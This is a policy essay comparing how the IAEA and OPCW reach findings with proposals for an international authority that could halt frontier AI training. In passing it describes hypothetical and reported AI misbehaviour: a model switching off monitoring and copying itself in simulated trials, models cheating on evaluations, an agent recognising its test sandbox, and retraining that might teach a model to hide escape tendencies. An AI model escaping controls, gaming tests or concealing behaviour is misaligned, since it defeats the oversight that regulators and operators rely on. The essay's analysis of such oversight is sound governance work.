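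The standard of proof also has a gap. Under the paper's proposal, institutes should "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the proposal requires a pause only if they determine that it does. This does not settle what happens when an institute can establish neither, which may be the usual result with current tests. Luca Righetti, whose argument the paper summarises, points out that a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti favours tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

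Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers responsible for showing that their models are safe, though they admit that nobody can yet fully prove this. Scholefield and colleagues would similarly let institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set level. They cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor. Engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage from known components and failure rates, but the institutes have no comparable method for loss of control.

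### An agency that could order a pause

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of AI far more capable than humans. Its drafters write that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, much like the OPCW's three organs.

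The draft bans all training above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the Executive Council grants an exception by a two-thirds vote. States must report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the agency can refuse them. Under Article IV, if monitoring then reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency may order a pause in that run or in a class of runs until it considers them safe.

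Article IV does not name the organ that would issue the order. The staff are the natural candidates because they would do the monitoring. But under Article III the Executive Council approves the secretariat's recommendations, and decisions not otherwise listed, which could include a pause, require a majority. Russia spent years contesting the OPCW secretariat's power to name attackers because the Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention it. A government whose laboratory received a pause order would probably begin by contesting who had the authority to issue it.

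The Director-General's emergency power is clearer, and effectively gives one technical official a trigger. If inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. If the Director-General lowered the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, every run above the new threshold would be illegal for a month without a vote by any government.

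Governments would keep some control over the Director-General through a 15-member Executive Council, which could recall that official by a two-thirds majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats but no vetoes. The threat of recall would be real, since the OPCW's first Director-General lost his job in 2002 after he became inconvenient to the United States.

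Another provision, in Article VII, requires AI chips to stay switched off if the agency cannot get sufficient assurance that they are not doing prohibited work. By contrast, when the IAEA cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, its Board may report the state, but the state can keep running its centrifuges.

| Step | Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025 version) | Draft treaty |
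|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | National institutes | Technical Secretariat |
| Judge the danger or breach | National institutes | The agency judges danger; the Executive Council determines violations |
| Decide on the stop | Follows from the institutes' finding | The agency, by a pause order; the Director-General, by changing thresholds for 30 days |
| Enforce it | Each state, within its borders | Each state at home; the Executive Council can call for sanctions; any state can take "Protective Actions" |

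These Protective Actions include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A state may take them if it has "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the main limits in order to build superintelligence. They are meant as a last resort, after sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but a state can skip those steps in an emergency. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if it was measured.

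Because no organ has to make a finding before a strike, the agency's judgement matters less at the most dangerous moment, and governments have a reason to hide things from inspectors. A state would worry about disclosing the location of a large data centre, just as Iran worried about disclosing the location of its uranium in 2026.

The two proposals differ most on whether it is safe to wait for a trigger. The 2024 article assumed that existing AI was far from the dangerous level, so states could sign a conditional treaty without giving anything up yet. The other proposal advises against merely keeping the option of a later shutdown, because the situation may not become much clearer "before it's too late". If so, a trigger authority might wait for evidence that does not arrive in time. A fixed ban, as in the second proposal, avoids that problem but would also stop a great deal of training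 that might have been harmless.

### Whether IAEA or OPCW staff can order a stop

IAEA and OPCW staff cannot order a state to stop an activity. Even the IAEA Board could only urge Iran to suspend enrichment, and the Security Council had to make that demand binding.

The OPCW's secretariat can name attackers in Syria without any government's approval, but its findings trigger no automatic consequences. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights a year after the first attribution report.

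The draft treaty's annotations cite the OPCW and the IAEA as precedents for setting up an agency. For Article IV, which contains the pause order, they cite the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals. The limits in all three were set in the treaty text, and none had an agency that could order anyone to stop. The pause order is therefore new. It may be a good idea, but its supporters cannot use the two agencies' record to show that it would work.

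The draft gives its agency less power to conduct challenge inspections than the OPCW has. A majority of the agency's Executive Council must approve each inspection, whereas the OPCW's Council can only vote to stop one. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

### How AI researchers describe the two agencies

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024), a Lawfare article, uses Iran and Syria to show how much enforcement depends on the great powers. It draws on a longer paper, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues 2024), which compares five arms control and export control arrangements. The general conclusion holds up well, but several details do not.

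| Claim | Where it appears | What the treaties and the record show |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW can remove a member | Article | Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it |
| Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW" | Article | Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council and remained a member |
| The IAEA found Iran in violation of the NPT | Both | The Board found non-compliance with the safeguards agreement that the NPT requires |
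| The Security Council recommended sanctions on Iran | Both | The sanctions were binding |
| Iran's secret nuclear work began in the late 1990s | Both | Iran had hidden conversion experiments since the 1980s |
| The two agencies can only report violations to the Security Council | Paper | They can also suspend a state's rights, and the OPCW can recommend collective measures |

The mistake about removal matters most for anyone designing an AI agency, because a violator that remains a member is still bound by its obligations and open to inspection. The longer paper describes both removal and Russia's loss of its seat correctly. But its statement that the agencies can only report violations contradicts its own account of the OPCW's penalties.

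Both texts also leave out the precedent closest to a trigger authority, the Conference's decision to have the secretariat name attackers. They describe Syria's suspension but not this earlier decision or how bitterly Russia fought it. The article treats the IAEA as a single body that evaluates evidence, so a reader would not learn that after inspectors report, governments vote on whether to find a state in non-compliance. The paper mentions the Board's role, and it ends with the question of which actions an AI agency should be able to take on its own, without proposing an answer.

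Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that IAEA staff use to evaluate states. She takes no side on whether an IAEA for AI should exist. Of the three tools she discusses in detail, she considers a database of public information the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version collects news, research papers and social media posts twice a day and ranks them by relevance before analysts check them. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. She considers voluntary reporting by AI companies the next easiest, and compulsory inventories of chips and other hardware the least feasible because only a central authority could demand them.

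Iran's case supports Krawec's interest in public information, since public allegations in 2002 prompted the IAEA to investigate. It also shows the risk of relying on voluntary reporting, because Iran ended its voluntary measures as soon as the Board reported it to the Security Council. The tool that most resembles nuclear accounting is also the one that requires a treaty before it can be used. Krawec writes that the IAEA staff's evaluations determine whether a state is in compliance, but those evaluations supply only the evidence and conclusions on which the Board may base a finding.

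*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows another idea from the IAEA, the distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Most of Iran's failures in 2003 concerned completeness. For AI, inspectors would ask whether a state had described its declared data centres truthfully and whether it had any it had not declared. Both questions are about obeying the rules, so a state could pass both tests and still be training a dangerous model.

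*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), subtitled "Building the Pause Button", calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. It describes the NPT and the IAEA as a system that both verifies and enforces the rules. That description is fair for verification but less so for enforcement, since Iran kept expanding its enrichment under UN sanctions.

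*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties among many states, an international institution supplies the inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The paper treats this as strong precedent for an international inspectorate for AI, whose findings, it argues, would be harder to dismiss as political. But the figures measure how often states chose each model, not how well it worked, and Russia, Syria and Iran have all dismissed international findings as political.

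Their proposal includes an automatic trigger for inspections but not for a halt. Unusual patterns of computing would set off an inspection without any state having to accuse another. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron. Syria, which had Russia's backing, fits this pattern, since the OPCW investigated the attacks there through special missions and a new team rather than through a challenge inspection.

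Most of the OPCW's attributions in Syria concerned chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, so investigators had to prove how someone had used it. This makes chemical weapons and AI less different than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest when they contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with chips that can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. But the OPCW's investigators could study an attack that had already happened, whereas an AI agency would have to judge what a model might do.

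### Doubts about an IAEA for AI

IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities can't be checked in a comparable way, and that verifying them requires an inspector as capable as the organisation under inspection. Recruiting such inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for some senior engineers at frontier AI companies.

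*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also cites Iran as proof that consequences can take decades. That overstates the delay, because the Security Council imposed its first sanctions 15 months after the Board's 2005 finding. However, the sanctions did not settle the dispute, which was still open in late 2026.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works with states' consent and has no enforcement powers, and says an AI agency would probably face similar constraints. These constraints would also apply to the draft treaty's pause order, since a government would still have to make the developer obey. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that AI develops faster than diplomacy and that companies might gain control over the body meant to regulate them.

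Scholefield and colleagues discuss two other sceptics, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who expect rivalry between governments and slow ratification to prevent a treaty for now. Klein and Patrick would rely instead on overlapping institutions and voluntary commitments, which would leave nobody with the power to order a halt.

Some people in the industry doubt the danger. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's AI chief, compared debating existential risk to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. His objection is a stronger argument against a fixed ban than against a conditional treaty, because if he is right, a compute limit would stop harmless work from the first day, while a competent trigger authority would rarely have reason to act.

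Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips would be easier to track than nuclear material because so few companies can make them. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written while Iran was being bombed, he argues that agreement on the facts does not resolve a conflict of interests. He thought nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, yet the bombing happened anyway. He is roughly right about the conclusions on Iran's declared enriched uranium, but Iran did dispute the findings about undeclared sites.

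Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors of AI companies might track the ten largest data centres but miss a company's decision to disable a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could help, but he does not think anyone knows whether they will.

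The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate if Iran broke the rules. Brundage thinks the comparable interval for AI could be months or seconds. If it is short, a trigger authority would have to act on earlier, more ambiguous signs rather than wait for proof that a developer had taken the last step. Governments would find those signs easier to dispute.

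## An AI halt finding put through the two agencies' procedures

Suppose the invented country of Arvania hosts a leading AI company and has joined a treaty on loss of control over AI. The treaty's threshold is a model escaping its operators' controls in at least 10 per cent of a standard set of simulated trials. Once the treaty's bodies establish that a model in training has reached this threshold, every member state must halt frontier training, as in the 2024 version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

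Arvania's AI safety institute tests a half-trained model. In 14 of 100 trials, the model switches off the monitoring software and copies itself to another machine. The institute concludes that the model has crossed the line.

If the model's true escape rate were exactly 10 per cent, about one set of trials in eight would still produce 14 or more escapes by chance. The result probably meets a "more likely than not" standard, but it would not convince a sceptic.

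### Through the IAEA's procedure

Under the IAEA's procedure, the testers take the place of inspectors and report to a Director General, who answers to a Board of 35 governments. Krawec describes how IAEA staff compare what a state declares with what inspectors collect and what they learn elsewhere, for example from news reports or other governments. In Arvania's case, they would compare the trials with the company's own logs and perhaps an employee's leak. If the logs showed that the monitoring software had crashed by itself in three of the 14 trials, the score would fall to 11, which a model exactly on the line would reach about 42 per cent of the time.

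The Director General can accept the institute's conclusion and report that the model has crossed the line, or he can soften it by reporting "results of serious concern", much as ElBaradei reported "breaches" and left out the term "non-compliance".

The report then goes to a vote of the Board, where Arvania has a seat as a leading AI state and can defend itself. Findlay thinks this makes such decisions look fairer to outsiders. He also compares them to impeachment, because the language is judicial but the proceedings are political. Suppose the Board votes 17 to 6, with 12 abstentions, to accept the report and finds that the model has crossed the line.

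The Board could easily dilute the report instead. The company might offer to pause this one model for three months, and the Board might then express concern, ask for new tests and thank the staff. In November 2003 the IAEA Board commended the secretariat's "professional and impartial efforts" in a resolution that stopped short of a finding of non-compliance (IAEA 2003). Arvania would attack the motives of the governments behind the vote, as Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did when it called the September 2005 resolution "an epitome of pressure by certain powers with excessive ambitions".

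Under the IAEA's rules, the Board's finding would not stop the training even if the Board accepted the report. The Board refers the case to the Security Council, where a veto from Arvania or an ally could end the matter. The Council could also send the case back, which Findlay describes as one of its tricks when members disagree or want to buy time. The Council might reasonably ask for 1,000 trials instead of 100. If the model escaped in 140 of them, chance would no longer plausibly explain the result. But the company could keep training during the new trials.

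The drafters could avoid the Council by making the halt follow directly from the Board's finding. Findlay warns that automatic penalties may make states hesitate to "convict", because they know the consequences in advance. In this example, the finding would fail by 11 votes to 12 if six of the 17 supporters changed sides.

### Through the OPCW's procedure

Under the OPCW's procedure, the institute sends its results to an international secretariat, whose investigators make the finding themselves. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the model crossed the line, and they can name the company and Arvania without a vote by any government.

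The investigators would start, as the OPCW's team does, by listing the possible accounts:

- The model escaped its controls, as the institute reported.
- A software fault let it out.
- The model broke the rules of the test to get a better score.
- The testers' instructions pushed it towards escaping.

Cheating is a realistic possibility, because AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating would not necessarily clear the model, because breaking out of a test is still a breakout even if the model did it to improve its score.

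Governments cannot vote this finding down, so Arvania would attack the secretariat's mandate, methods and staff. If an investigator thought the trials were badly designed, the objection would probably leak, as Henderson's did over Douma.

Governments would dilute the response when they chose the measures. Suppose 26 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to give Arvania a deadline, with 4 against and 11 abstaining. The motion fails because it needs 28 votes. Without the Council's recommendation, the Conference cannot suspend Arvania's rights. It can still recommend collective measures, such as ending sales of AI chips to Arvania. A vote of 80 to 30 with 60 abstentions would be enough, because the Conference does not count abstentions. But each government would decide whether to follow the recommendation, and the company could keep training with the chips it already had.

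### What 994 days would mean for AI

Governments took 994 days to go from the secretariat's report on Iran to a binding demand. ElBaradei's report, in the version the IAEA released, is dated 10 November 2003. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, according to the IAEA (2005) vote tally. It reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and the Council made its demand on 31 July.

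One way to compare this with the pace of AI is by the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI reports that this length has been doubling every few months in its tests of hacking skills. If it doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) over *D* days. The table uses a *T* of four months, or about 122 days.

| Interval | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
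|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: secretariat's report to Board's finding | 684 | 5.6 | 49 times |
| Iran: Board's finding to referral | 133 | 1.1 | 2 times |
| Iran: referral to Council's binding demand | 177 | 1.5 | 3 times |
| Iran: whole sequence | 994 | 8.2 | About 290 times |
| Syria: first attribution report to loss of voting rights | 378 | 3.1 | 9 times |

If the best models could do an hour's work on the day of the report, they could do about seven working weeks' work by the day of the binding demand. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. The amount of work they could do would grow about 44-fold if it doubled every six months, and about 1,900-fold if it doubled every three.

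This calculation is better evidence of pace than of danger. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow, and a model that can hack for longer is not necessarily more likely to escape control. AISI also found that raising the limit on the computing a model may use in a test changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. Nobody knows whether the trend would last another 33 months.

A stronger objection to using the 994 days at all is that governments chose much of the delay to give diplomacy time. Langenbach writes that Britain, France and Germany wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme for military purposes. The Board needed only a day to make its finding on North Korea in 1993.

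The objection is right that the procedure itself can be fast, at least up to the Board's finding. But governments would have even more reason to delay over AI, because a halt would harm many of them far more than a finding against Iran did. The delay over Iran also had some benefit because Iran suspended enrichment for part of it, but there would be no comparable benefit if Arvania's company kept training while governments talked.

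### A forecast of danger

The Board's finding of non-compliance in September 2005 concerned Iran's past failures. The 14 escapes in Arvania are also past events, but they happened in a simulation. A worldwide halt to training makes sense only if they are a sign that this model or a later one could escape its operators in reality. Nobody can test that prediction directly without risking a real escape.

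The second finding in the same resolution was closer to a forecast. In it, the IAEA Board cited Iran's "history of concealment" and the resulting lack of confidence that its programme was peaceful.

A numerical threshold reduces the problem because governments would argue about the forecast while negotiating the treaty, and afterwards the institute would only have to count escapes. But models may change a great deal after the negotiators have set the threshold at 10 per cent. Arvania could then accept the count of 14 but deny that it meant danger, an argument Iran could not make about a failure to declare uranium.

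Later evidence is also less likely to confirm an AI finding. The weapons found in Syria in 2026 confirmed the secretariat's old doubts about Assad's declaration. But if Arvania's model never finishes training, it will cause no disaster, and critics can claim it never would have.

Sometimes investigators would have a real incident to work with. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). Evidence from such an incident is more like the OPCW's evidence from Syria than a forecast is. But under a treaty that required an incident first, action would come only after a model had got out of control. An institute that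 had lost control of its own test would also be easier to discredit.

### Evidence that changes with the test

A model's score can change with the test conditions, whereas the proportion of uranium-235 in a particle of enriched uranium is the same whichever laboratory measures it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice always to interpret cyber results in light of the computing budget behind them. Tests with smaller computing budgets can make a model look less capable, and AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

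Suppose the Arvanian company repeats the trials with a tenth of the institute's budget and gets 6 escapes in 100. Both results can be correct but fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the treaty would have to fix the budget as well as the percentage. A fixed budget would go out of date if developers or users began to run their models for longer than the testers did.

A model may also react to being tested. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A model that can recognise a test could behave better during it, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, although this case does not show that the agent changed its behaviour.

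This would matter if the company retrained its model and came back with 3 escapes in 100. Iran similarly argued in 2005 that it had already corrected its breaches. The IAEA could check part of that claim by measuring nuclear material, but Arvania's institute could not easily tell whether the retraining had removed the model's tendency to escape or taught the model to hide it.

The swipe samples from Natanz also needed interpretation, so the contrast is not absolute. But the dispute was about where the particles had come from, not how enriched they were.

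### Institutes that depend on governments and developers

Iran and Syria were not major powers and could not veto action at the Security Council. An AI finding would probably concern a company in the United States or China, both of which have a veto. Findlay argues that a secretariat cannot risk losing the complete confidence of a major power, especially one that provides much of its funding. If Arvania were such a power, the Director General would be risking the agency's future as well as his own job.

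National institutes are even more exposed to government pressure, because their staff work for one government, while IAEA and OPCW staff take an oath to act in the interests of the organisation and not of their home country. Findlay points out that governments can remove the heads of national nuclear regulators who displease them, as Canada's did in 2008. Arvania's government could remove the head of its institute before any report reached the Director General.

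The institutes also need the companies' cooperation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute has no regulatory power and that developers do not tell its researchers how they train the top models. That is a serious gap for a trigger meant to work during training. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the U.S. government tests models under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

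An institute can also lose access because of a foreign government. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until after an American review, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

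Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relies on de Zoete's institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

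The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the American government had reversed the request. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* includes his answer when Bloomberg asked how long it would last. He was confident that Britain could test the latest models, but conceded that a country relying on "someone else's technology" should not assume any arrangement is permanent.

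The reversal weakens McBride's prediction, but not his point about dependence. Decisions made in Washington ended Britain's early access to the models and later restored it. In between, Britain's institute could only ask for the models back. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, has a legal right of entry under a safeguards agreement. Iran often obstructed inspectors, but the agency could then report the obstruction to the Board.

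A host government can also act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 the American government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, without needing an international finding. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this block, which ended after weeks of negotiations, with a White House official's statement that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The block restricted who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training new ones.

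### A halt at home

The governments that found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 did not have to stop their own nuclear programmes. In the Arvanian case, a government that votes for the finding also votes to halt frontier training at home. Governments with leading AI companies would therefore have a reason to oppose even a sound finding.

Most members of a 35-seat Board would have no such companies. They could outvote the host governments and would lose little by doing so, so the finding might be easy to adopt by simple majority. But the host governments would still have to enforce the halt, and they might refuse or leave the treaty.

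Some findings could be more credible because a halt would also hurt the country reporting them. Arvania's institute has reported a result that would halt training by its own country's leading company, so nobody could easily accuse it of trying to weaken a competitor. Russia could accuse Western governments of using the attacks in Syria against an opponent, because they lost little from the findings against Assad's government. The argument is weaker for a country that is behind in AI, which would lose less from a general halt than the leaders would and might gain time to catch up.

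### Whether rival institutes could confirm the result

In one respect, an AI finding could be easier to accept than a finding about a chemical attack. The Arvanian company could save an exact copy of the half-trained model, and several institutes could test it. In contrast, nobody can rerun the attack on Douma, and the two cylinders no longer exist.

Suppose institutes in two rival countries repeat the trials and count 13 and 16 escapes. With Arvania's 14, the total is 43 in 300. A model exactly on the line would produce a total at least that high only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for Arvania's result alone. More importantly, a rival government could hardly dismiss its own institute's result. Disagreement would also be useful, because the institutes could compare their methods and look for the cause.

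Institutes have already tested models together. AISI and its American counterpart examined OpenAI's o1 model and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An international network of institutes met in Seoul that month to work on best practice for such tests.

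These examples are encouraging for the method, but the institutes involved belong to two allies. Their agreement about a Chinese model does not show that a Chinese institute would confirm their results, or that Americans would accept a Chinese result about an American model. Also, if all three institutes use the same badly designed trials, repeating them will not correct the flaw, and their 300 results could be wrong in the same way.

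Access is the larger obstacle. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and test it. The Arvanian model is unfinished and secret, and a copy would be worth a great deal to a competitor. The United States was reluctant to let even Britain test new American models before its own review, and it would be far more reluctant to let China do so. Rival testers might instead work on the developer's premises without taking a copy, but they would depend on the developer's equipment and on its assurance that they were testing the right model.
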